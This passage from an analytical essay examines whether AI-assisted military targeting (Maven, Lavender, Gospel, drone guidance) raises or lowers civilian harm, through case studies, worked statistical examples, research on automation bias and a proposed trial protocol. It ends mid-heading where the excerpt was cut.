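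Central Command then told the investigators that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It also said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Both statements can be true, but the first is then weak evidence that AI was not used. If nobody records the use of AI, an investigation will find no indication of it even if it was used.

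Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, drew the same conclusion in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). She said the second answer implies that the military keeps no record that would let it trace the source of the intelligence behind a target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology that had helped select the target.

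Such tracing seems feasible. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, acknowledged in 2025 that the agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. For this tracing to work, a force would have to copy that label into its record of each strike.

Even with a complete record, al-Rawi's death might not be evidence about Maven's accuracy. If the car was a legitimate target, the software identified it correctly and his death was collateral damage. If it was the wrong car, investigators would need to know whether Maven or an analyst had picked it. The Independent quotes Central Command as saying it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate. The estimation method leaves out passers-by whom analysts can't predict, so staff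 could follow it correctly and still kill someone in the street.

If Moore's account is accurate, one could treat the whole night as a small sample. One accepted harmful strike among 85 is a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 6.4%. The interval is wide, the night had no comparison group, and the number of harmful strikes is disputed. Local reports gave a toll of up to three civilians and five medical workers from an Iraqi militia.

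### The car that people had missed

Maven's part in an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha became public only in 2026. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the surveillance aircraft were watching it. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. According to Shabibi, Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

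On this account, the software worked as designed, since it detected a real vehicle. Someone then had to judge whether the men inside were a threat, and better image recognition might not have helped with that. If the men had been armed and coming to al-Baghdadi's aid, the same detection might have saved American lives.

The baseline here is probably zero harm, since nobody would have attacked a car they hadn't noticed. A more sensitive detector can therefore increase civilian harm even if it makes no recognition errors.

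The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. A study based on official casualty figures would therefore count Barisha as a case in which Maven found a target and no civilians were harmed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157. Some early reports had put the toll at 175.

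The Minab school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2016 it had its own boundary walls and three separate gates, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to US officials quoted in American reporting, which the Chinese news site Phoenix summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures. The database that Central Command used still listed the school as part of the compound.

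In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. They told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked like a common human one. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign told him that analysts had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school. A simple internet search might have found the school, since a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

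Later leaks attributed a larger role to Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Maven Smart System recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

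The two accounts are compatible. People let the database go out of date, the software passed on the old entry, and some staff who might have caught the error assumed the software had checked it. 凤凰网 reports that they expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

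Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, some staff were waiting for a warning from one piece of software while others dismissed warnings from the same software or another one. The Pentagon's investigation could settle the matter, but by late October 2026 the department had not published it or announced a release date. The UN mission's published report concluded that the attack resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target, as Rona explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026). The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

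It is unclear how much harm Maven added at Minab. The site was probably on a target list that US officials had built up over decades, so a slower staff without Maven might have attacked it too. But they might have used the extra hours to look at a recent photograph. The case is good evidence that a force shouldn't assume its targeting software has checked the data it works from, though it doesn't show that the software misread an image.

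AI might even have prevented the strike if the force had used it differently. According to Albergotti, reviewers can send a target for computer analysis that compares satellite images over time, but they normally do so only after noticing something odd, so the software usually isn't used on targets where they have noticed nothing. As an invented example, suppose a force automatically checked all of its first 1,000 targets, ten of which had changed use, and the software caught 90% of those ten while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Staff would have to examine 9 + 99 = 108 flagged sites. At 20 minutes each, that would take 36 hours, or a little over seven hours for five people. A delay of one working day seems acceptable when the attacker chooses the date the war starts.

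The rest of the Iran campaign offers no easy comparison either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month with Maven's help. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials say they relied on Maven both to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. If Maven contributed to most of the strikes, there may be no similar group of strikes made without it. The available tolls also tend to count the harm from American and Israeli attacks together. Militaries have little reason to keep a comparison group if, as former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor, they deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

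### Drones in Ukraine

Many attack drones in Ukraine have terminal guidance. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person selects the target, this isn't an autonomous targeting system. The swarm near Bakhmut and the Russian drones that flew into Zaporizhzhia were closer to one.

Terminal guidance could reduce or increase harm to civilians. It makes a jammed drone more likely to reach the vehicle the operator chose, when it might otherwise come down on somebody's house. But if a family walks up to that vehicle after the link has failed, the operator can no longer call off the attack.

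Most public evidence concerns how well the software finds military targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Military Times and Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). His company and others in Ukraine leave the final strike to a person, partly because of the risk to civilians. An early version of Maven that the United States gave Ukraine also had mixed results, according to Airwars, and dense foliage and decoys are known to hinder it.

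These reports deal with missed targets, and a drone that overlooks a hidden tank doesn't hurt civilians by missing it. Judging the risk to civilians would require knowing how often the software locks on to the wrong object and how often someone walks into the drone's path after the operator has lost control. Brigades that fly the same model with and without the guidance software could collect this information from flights on which the radio link failed. They would need the drone's last video, the place where it came down, and a check on the ground for anyone hurt there. Drones without guidance need equally careful follow-up, because one that crashes three streets from its target may leave no video of the people it injures.

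### Designs that could isolate an effect

Any field study has to start with a record of which strikes used AI, and that record needs more than a yes/no box. In Barisha, Maven reportedly found a target that nobody else had seen, while in Minab it recommended one that had been in a database for years. Both strikes would be marked "yes", but their baselines are probably quite different. The record should therefore state which software version was used, at which step, and whether people already knew of the target. It should also include attacks the force considered but did not carry out.

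Mistakes in recording which strikes used the system make a real effect look smaller. Suppose 10% of strikes are harmful without the system and 5% with it, but a fifth of the strikes recorded in each group belong in the other. The rates will appear to be 9% and 6%, and a study would need about 1,200 strikes in each group to detect the difference, instead of 435.

With a reliable record, analysts can match strikes that used the system with similar strikes that did not. The invented figures below show why the strikes have to be similar.

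| Harmful strikes | Human-directed | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| In the countryside | 2 of 100 (2%) | 9 of 300 (3%) |
| In towns | 45 of 300 (15%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| All | 47 of 400 (11.8%) | 27 of 400 (6.8%) |

The system does worse in both the countryside and towns, yet its overall rate of civilian harm is much lower because the force used it mostly in the countryside. Analysts can avoid this misleading result by comparing towns with towns and countryside with countryside. For real strikes, they would also match on the type of target, the time of day, the weapon, the urgency and the rules in force. Staff would have to record all of these before they knew the strike's outcome.

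Matching can't correct for unrecorded factors, such as a commander's habit of ignoring the software near schools. It also fails for targets that only the software could find. The car in Barisha, for example, has no human-directed counterpart. Leaving such cases out would hide one of the main ways a system can add to civilian harm.

A force can deal with changes that affect everyone, such as the looser rules in Somalia, by tracking units that did not receive the system:

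effect = change in the units with the system − change in the units without it.

Suppose the harmful-strike rate rises from 14% to 20% in units with the system, much as it did in Somalia, and from 12% to 19% in units without it. The estimated effect is 6 − 7 = −1 percentage point, so the system would have slightly reduced harm even though harm rose after it arrived.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. Analysts can check whether the groups' rates moved together in earlier years, but a match would only make the assumption more plausible, not prove it. They need strike and casualty records for both groups from before and after the system was introduced, the dates of every change in rules, approval or staffing, and information on whether the equipped units passed targets to the others. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about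 1,000 strikes per group in each period. US strikes in Iraq and Syria could not serve as the comparison for Somalia, because Maven arrived in all three countries in the same month.

A force that introduces a system gradually can do better by drawing lots for the order in which units receive it. Suppose it has 12 units and equips three each quarter. Analysts can compare three equipped units with nine still waiting in the first quarter, six with six in the second, and nine with three in the third. By the fourth quarter every unit has the system, so there is no comparison group. If headquarters loosens its rules for all units in the second quarter, the change affects both equipped and waiting units, so analysts won't mistake it for an effect of the software. Drawing lots also stops commanders from giving the system first to their best crews or their easiest areas.

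Analysts would need a record of every software update and of the date each unit began using the system, which may be weeks after delivery. Investigators would have to spend as long looking for harm from waiting units as from equipped ones. With only 12 units, one reckless commander could still distort the result, however many strikes there were. But some units have to wait anyway, so drawing lots would be little extra work for the force. Analysts could also compare the total number of civilians harmed per unit per month, which would include harm from any extra strikes the system made possible.

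## Could a more accurate system still harm more civilians?

If a targeting system halves the average civilian harm per strike, total harm still rises once the force carries out more than twice as many strikes. Supporters and critics of AI targeting can both be right about the same war, because supporters mostly talk about errors and critics often talk about the number of strikes.

### The break-even point

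Write *N* for the number of strikes and *h* for the average number of civilians that each one kills or injures, so that the total is *N* × *h*. Total harm rises when

*N*(system) / *N*(baseline) > *h*(baseline) / *h*(system).

| Fall in harm per strike | Total harm rises if the number of strikes grows more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold |

US strikes in Somalia increased 2.4-fold after Maven arrived, so civilian harm per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total from rising.

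The formula treats the extra strikes as similar to the rest, which they may not be. Suppose a force would carry out *N* strikes anyway, and the system lowers their average harm from *h*₁ to *h*₂. It also leads to *M* additional strikes, which harm an average of *h*₃ civilians each. The total then rises when

*M* × *h*₃ > *N* × (*h*₁ − *h*₂).

If a system cuts the average number of civilians harmed per strike from 0.5 to 0.25, it spares 25 civilians over 100 strikes. If it also leads to additional strikes on family homes that harm one civilian each, 26 of those strikes would make total harm higher than before. If the additional strikes hit remote rocket launchers and harm an average of 0.05 civilians each, total harm would be higher only after more than 500 of them.

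### What used to limit the number of strikes

The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. Armed forces often leave such targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they can't find and process enough of them. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises an argument he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany that decision-support systems are removing this limit on capacity, so a force can cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. They worry most about bitter conflicts, where moral and practical restraint is already weak.

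To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The AI system would generate 18,250 targets in a year, about 183 times as many. If the force attacked them all, harm per strike would have to fall by 99.5% to keep total harm from rising. Few forces could strike 50 targets a day for a year, but a large one could easily reach that pace. US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month in the 2026 war with Iran.

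Better classification does not answer this argument, because every target in the example is lawful. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* adds that parties under pressure may stretch the law to cover more kinds of target, and gives AI targeting in Iran as an example.

The argument relies on a claim about how armies behave, which Shereshevsky says rests on theory, not data. He leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would strike just as widely without the software, up to the limit of what their staff could manage. The answer depends on what a force is short of. If it has spare aircraft and bombs but too few targets, software that finds targets will lead to more strikes. If it has more targets than bombs, a longer list lets commanders choose better targets, which could reduce harm.

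In Gaza, targets seem to have been scarce. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary from a British defence think tank, says the military apparently moved towards striking targets as they appeared after it had used up those stored in advance. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets. This supports Shereshevsky and Shany, since software would have relieved the shortage. But the officer also recalled the instruction "Whatever is possible, bomb it." Without software to supply targets, an army with that attitude might have bombed ones that had been checked less well.

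### Lavender and Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's Lavender system comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. It describes software that marked Gazans as suspected militants for the military to kill. A separate system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), identifies buildings and facilities. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited Gospel with greatly increasing the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports a claim that Gospel produces targets "almost automatically", and an earlier headline on the same site put the output at 100 a day.

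The table compares the main reports about Lavender with the reply the Israeli military (IDF) sent to the Guardian in 2024. The number of people marked comes from Democracy Now!'s interview with Abraham. The review time comes from the extract published as Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), and the error rate and the limits on civilian deaths come from RUSI.

| What was reported | What the Israeli military replied |
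|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and does not list people cleared for attack |
| About 10% of them were misidentified, which the military considered tolerable | The military uses no AI that identifies "terrorist operatives" or predicts who is one |
| Staff spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
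| Commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and over 100 for a senior commander | Staff assess the expected harm of each strike individually |
| A system called "Where's Daddy?" helped the military strike marked men at home with their families | There is no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

Some of these statements are compatible. The military describes what its directives require of analysts, while Abraham's sources describe what staff did in the early weeks, and soldiers don't always follow directives. A database that helps analysts find suspected fighters is still a decision-support system, so calling Lavender a database doesn't resolve much. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant and whether commanders followed fixed limits.

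Other observers disagree about the review times. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite a later Washington Post investigation and think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI finds hurried reviews plausible because the military hit so many targets, but says nobody can verify the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

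If reviewers did spend 20 seconds on each name, checking 37,000 names took about 206 working hours. At ten minutes per name, it would have taken about 6,170 hours, or 39 days for a team of 20 working eight hours a day. An army of Israel's size could have assigned that many reviewers, so a 20-second review would have been a choice to save time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse.

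### Wrong people and accepted deaths

Press coverage of Lavender focused on its 10% error rate. According to Ynetnews, the figure came from the intelligence unit itself, which checked a random sample of the people Lavender had marked and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. Because the unit sampled only marked people, the 90% is a positive predictive value. If the unit checked Lavender's output against the same phone records and informants that Lavender had used, it would have missed many errors.

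The 90% figure also covers only one of several steps. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the legal question of who may be attacked from classifying a particular person and from locating that person. If the classification and the address are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, only 81% of strikes are aimed at a militant who is at that address.

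A system that scored perfectly at every step would still cause the civilian harm that commanders accept. Suppose there are 1,000 strikes on men at home, 10% of the men are misidentified, and each strike also kills three civilian bystanders. Three is an invented average. The reported limits were much higher, but they were maximums and don't show how many people usually died.

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
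|---|---|---|
| Target was a militant | 900 | 900 × 3 = 2,700 |
| Target was a civilian | 100 | 100 × (1 + 3) = 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

A perfect classifier would prevent 400 deaths, or 13%, if the force cancelled the 100 mistaken strikes. If the force instead carried out 100 strikes on real militants, those would kill 300 bystanders, and the classifier would prevent only 100 deaths overall. Waiting until the men had left home might prevent far more. If it halved the number of bystanders killed per strike, total deaths would fall to 1,600 without any improvement in the software.

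Commanders also decide how important a person must be before they bomb a house to kill him. Fortune (2024), summarising the +972 investigation, reports that the military had previously reserved such killings for senior operatives. Extending them to junior militants was a policy decision, but software may have made it practical. If each file took an hour to compile by hand, 20 analysts working eight hours a day would need more than seven months to compile files on 37,000 people. The reports from Gaza fit the argument about restraint well on this point.

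### Do people trust the machine too much?

Many lawyers and ethicists expect the person who approves targets to accept the system's recommendations without properly checking them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. They have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

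Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa tested which of these dominates when soldiers decide on strikes. For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), they built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan for each participant to judge a simulated target using intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

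Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detail about the evidence behind a recommendation. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias and warns against relying too heavily on a single study. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), who had read the paper, noted that participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

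Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found nearly the opposite. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% in the second (423 people). Across all disagreements, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

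These participants were civilians trying to remember a symbol they had barely seen, so it was reasonable for them to take advice. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but they never learned how often it was wrong. The experiments show that people under uncertainty defer to a confident machine, but there was no human adviser for comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have deferred just as much to a person.

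Kahn and colleagues did include both AI and human advisers. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, over ten rounds. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets changed their answers about equally often for AI and human advisers, but nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

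Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include nearly all of these rounds, even those where a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change.

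The type of task may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from scans. Of those who learned which suspect an AI had chosen, 35% chose the same one, compared with none of those who did not. But in *Robots in the moral loop*, military decision-makers who received ethical advice from a machine often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. The Australian Army Research Centre likewise found in realistic simulations that people may ignore a system's data. People seem more willing to defer to a machine about what a picture shows than about whether a strike is worth the deaths it will cause. If so, human review would be weakest at catching misidentifications, even though that is one of its purposes.

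Abraham's sources describe an army that gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and none of these experiments reproduces that situation. Staff who follow such an order may approve the software's targets even if they distrust it. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish automation bias from procedures that instruct people to trust a system too much. Their cadets could not change their answers in rounds without advice, so the experiment could not measure the error of doing nothing because no alert appeared. Some staff reportedly made that error before the strike on the school in Minab.

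Distrust of the AI doesn't necessarily lower total harm either. If staff approve 60% of 100 human recommendations, they carry out 60 strikes, but if they approve only 50% of 300 AI recommendations, they carry out 150. If they reject good and bad recommendations equally often, the share of strikes that hit the wrong person stays the same. With an autonomous targeting system, trust matters earlier, when a commander decides where to release the weapons and how many. The number of attacks is also no longer limited by how fast people can read and approve recommendations.

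### Shorter wars, safer soldiers and stricter limits

Supporters can reply that a higher rate of strikes is worth it if the war ends sooner, as Deptula argues. If civilian harm rises from 10 people a day to 30, the war must last less than a third as long for total harm to fall. Gaza is a discouraging example, because the fighting was still going on when researchers surveyed households there in January 2025, 15 months after it began. This doesn't refute the claim, because nobody knows how long the war would have lasted with fewer targets. But anyone who makes this argument should say how much shorter the war would have to be and why the enemy would give up by then.

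Arkin's point that a machine needn't fire to protect itself is more promising on the ground than in air strikes, for instance at a checkpoint where a frightened soldier might shoot at a car that fails to stop. According to RUSI, militants in Gaza had no real air defences, so Israeli aircrews were already fairly safe, and their safety evidently didn't make commanders cautious about bystanders. RUSI also argues that Israel preferred air strikes to ground operations partly to protect its soldiers, even when this put more civilians at risk. An army with ground robots might send them into a building it would otherwise bomb, and fewer people might die, but it might also send them into buildings it would otherwise leave alone.

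The same doubt applies to decisions to go to war. Leaders who risk no soldiers may use force in disputes they would otherwise have settled or ignored. Those attacks would not have happened without the system, so all the civilian harm they cause is additional. *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, from the Center for International Policy, reviews a book by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg on how uncrewed systems change leaders' behaviour. Experiments can test parts of this question. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied how much autonomy a weapon had in three surveys of Americans and asked whether respondents supported using force. But public support is only one influence on a government, so even a large effect in such surveys would be weak evidence about how many wars it starts.

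The best reply is that commanders can limit strikes whatever software they use. In the version War on the Rocks summarises, the systems only support decisions, commanders remain accountable, and an enemy who hides among civilians leaves tragic but lawful choices. RUSI criticises Israel but also attributes failures of accuracy or discrimination to human choices. A force could cap its daily strikes, forbid attacks on junior fighters in their homes or set a minimum review time. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest that the law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. They acknowledge that "high-value" would be difficult to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more fighters among civilians.

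Such limits would work if forces kept to them, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Civilian deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan fell in the years when the US tightened its rules. However, the US military later dropped the casualty cut-off from its doctrine, and Israel reportedly raised its limits at the start of the war in Gaza. A force that buys software to find more targets has a reason to resist a cap on striking them.

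### Separating the system from the policy

If a force adds the system and keeps its rules the same, an evaluator can count whatever changes as an effect of the system. That includes misidentifications, wrong addresses, the reach of the blast, the way real staff respond to recommendations, and strikes on targets that nobody would otherwise have found. Policy, rather than the system, determines the number of civilian deaths that commanders may accept, the rank that justifies a strike on a home, any cap on strikes, and the decision to go to war.

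Shorter review times can result from policy, as when headquarters orders 20-second reviews, or from the system itself, as when staff speed up without being told to because recommendations are piling up. A trial that gives reviewers a whole afternoon for ten targets will miss the system's effect.

But evaluators can't ignore policy, because the system's effect may depend on it. In this invented example, the strict rules cap strikes at 100 and limit the civilian deaths that commanders may accept, while the loose rules do neither.

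| Civilians harmed | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 100 strikes × 0.4 = 40 | 100 strikes × 0.3 = 30 |
| Loose rules | 100 strikes × 1.0 = 100 | 300 strikes × 0.6 = 180 |

The system lowers the harm per strike under both sets of rules, but the total number of civilians harmed falls by 10 under the strict rules and rises by 80 under the loose ones. A trial under the strict rules would correctly show a benefit, but the same software would have the opposite effect if the force then loosened its rules. Evaluators should state which rules they tested a system under, and repeat the comparison under any others that the force might adopt in a war.

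## What would adequate validation require, and who could carry it out?

An armed force could use methods from medical research to test whether an autonomous targeting system spares civilians. In one recent trial, Swedish researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups, used AI to help read the mammograms of one group, and waited to see which cancers the readers had missed. No force appears to have published anything comparable for a targeting system. A force that wanted to do so would have to commit to the terms of the comparison before it knew the result.

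### A protocol in eight steps

Suppose an army flies attack drones by remote control, and a manufacturer offers software that would let the drones choose and attack vehicles by themselves inside an area a commander sets. The army could use the following method to find out whether the software would reduce civilian harm.

1. Write down the claim, the mission and the alternative. The claim might be that, in attacks on vehicles within ten kilometres of the front and under the present rules, drones that choose their own targets harm fewer civilians than drones flown by the same brigades' pilots. The pilots should have the same recognition software on their screens, or the trial will credit autonomy with what the software did. A written claim also stops the manufacturer from testing against tanks in open country and selling the result for use in towns.
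2. Choose the measure and the smallest improvement that would matter. What should fall is the number of civilians killed or injured per situation in which a brigade considers an attack. Because one disaster can dominate that number, the army might use the harmful-strike rate for its main statistical test and report the other measures beside it. It needs several hundred attacks in each group to detect a halving of the rate, and several thousand to detect a fall of a fifth. An army that chooses its measure after seeing the data can pick whichever one happened to improve.
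3. Test the system before it can hurt anyone. It should pass on images from places it has never seen, on a range, in exercises and in a shadow trial, with a separate pass mark for each kind of terrain. These tests should catch gross faults, such as a drone that attacks tractors.
4. Introduce the system in stages, and draw lots for the order in which brigades receive it. At first an operator could veto each attack, then the drones could attack without a veto on open ground, and only later near villages. This keeps a fault from reaching every brigade at once. Good results from the first stage don't carry over to the second, because the operator may have been catching the errors.
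5. Log every attack when it happens, including whether the system chose the target and which software version it ran. The log should also cover attacks that a brigade considered and called off. Without such a log, an army ends up like US Central Command after the death in al-Qaim, unable to say which strikes had used AI.
6. Look for civilian harm in the same way in both groups, using local reports, outside organisations and site visits. If investigators search harder in one group, that group will look more dangerous.
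7. Agree in advance when to stop. The army could suspend the system once harmful strikes reach a set number, and also after any attack that kills ten or more civilians, until investigators know why. Commanders who have reorganised their brigades around a weapon will be reluctant to give it up, so somebody else should make this decision. A major software update should send the system back to the third step.
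8. Give an independent auditor the log, the casualty findings and the right to publish the result. Otherwise the army can announce a good result and keep a bad one secret.

An army should start by keeping a log that records which software version chose each target, even if it has no plans for a trial. It can repair some other omissions later, by sending investigators back to a site or calculating a different measure, but it can't recover the name of a version used two years ago if nobody wrote it down.

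### Finding the harm that a desk review misses

Site visits are expensive and sometimes dangerous, but the army doesn't have to visit every site. Staff can first review video and outside reports for all attacks. Investigators then visit a random sample of the attacks that the desk review cleared, and the army scales up what they find:

estimated harmful strikes = strikes the review found + (strikes it cleared × share of visited sites with harm).

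The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Pilots | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Desk review finds civilian harm | 60 | 40 |
| Desk review clears | 940 | 960 |
| Cleared sites that investigators visit | 200 | 200 |
| Visited sites where they find harm | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| Estimated harmful strikes | 60 + 19 = 79 | 40 + 58 = 98 |

On the desk review alone, the autonomous drones look a third safer, and the difference is statistically significant. After the site visits they look worse, so the army would no longer have any reason to announce an improvement. It would have to visit more sites to tell which of the two is safer, because the new difference rests largely on 16 cases and could easily be due to chance.

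The investigators shouldn't know which attacks the software directed. This is easier here than in most field studies, because both groups use the same drones and witnesses would seldom notice a difference. For sites behind enemy lines, investigators can telephone residents and study satellite images, but those methods will miss some harm that a visit would reveal. If the autonomous drones fly deeper into enemy territory than the pilots' drones, the army should compare only attacks in places that investigators can reach, and limit its conclusion to those places.

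### What the mammography trial could rely on

In the Swedish trial, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-scoring images and two read the high-scoring ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
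| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row depends on the one above it. With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers and missed 82, so they found 80.5% of the 420 total. Without the follow-up, the researchers would have known how many cancers each method found but not how many it missed. AI did not increase false alarms.

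The main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% in interim results, so the researchers mainly needed to show that women would not be worse off. They decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers. The cancers were 12% rarer with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% rarer to 18% more common. AI therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it was better by this measure. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have done no harm for years.

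Because autonomous drones keep soldiers out of danger, their supporters might also settle for showing that the drones are not much worse for civilians. With a baseline of 10% and the same margin, the army could then adopt a system that harms civilians in almost 12% of attacks, or up to 20 additional harmful strikes per thousand. Civilians would bear this added risk, while soldiers would get the protection. Such a result wouldn't support the claim that the system reduces civilian harm.

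The trial also included a safety check after the first 80,000 women had joined. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI unsafe if it found three or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. It had found about six per 1,000.

Much of this would work in a war. Random assignment made the two groups of women alike, apart from chance differences, in age, health and everything else that might affect the result, and an army can assign at random too. Consent would not work the same way, because a family living near the front can't decline to take part. The women could decline, and they had come for screening and stood to benefit from it.

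Follow-up is the biggest practical difference between a trial of cancer screening and a trial of a targeting system. A tumour that a radiologist misses usually keeps growing until a doctor finds it, and Swedish hospitals record the diagnosis. If a drone strike kills a farmer misidentified as a fighter, no later event corrects the record. His relatives may have fled, and the army may not want to look for them. Pathologists can also test tissue for cancer, but there is no laboratory test for whether a dead man was taking part in the fighting. Lack of consent raises the question of whether to run a trial at all, but without follow-up, even a trial that everyone approved of would give the wrong answer.

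### Would a trial experiment on people without their consent?

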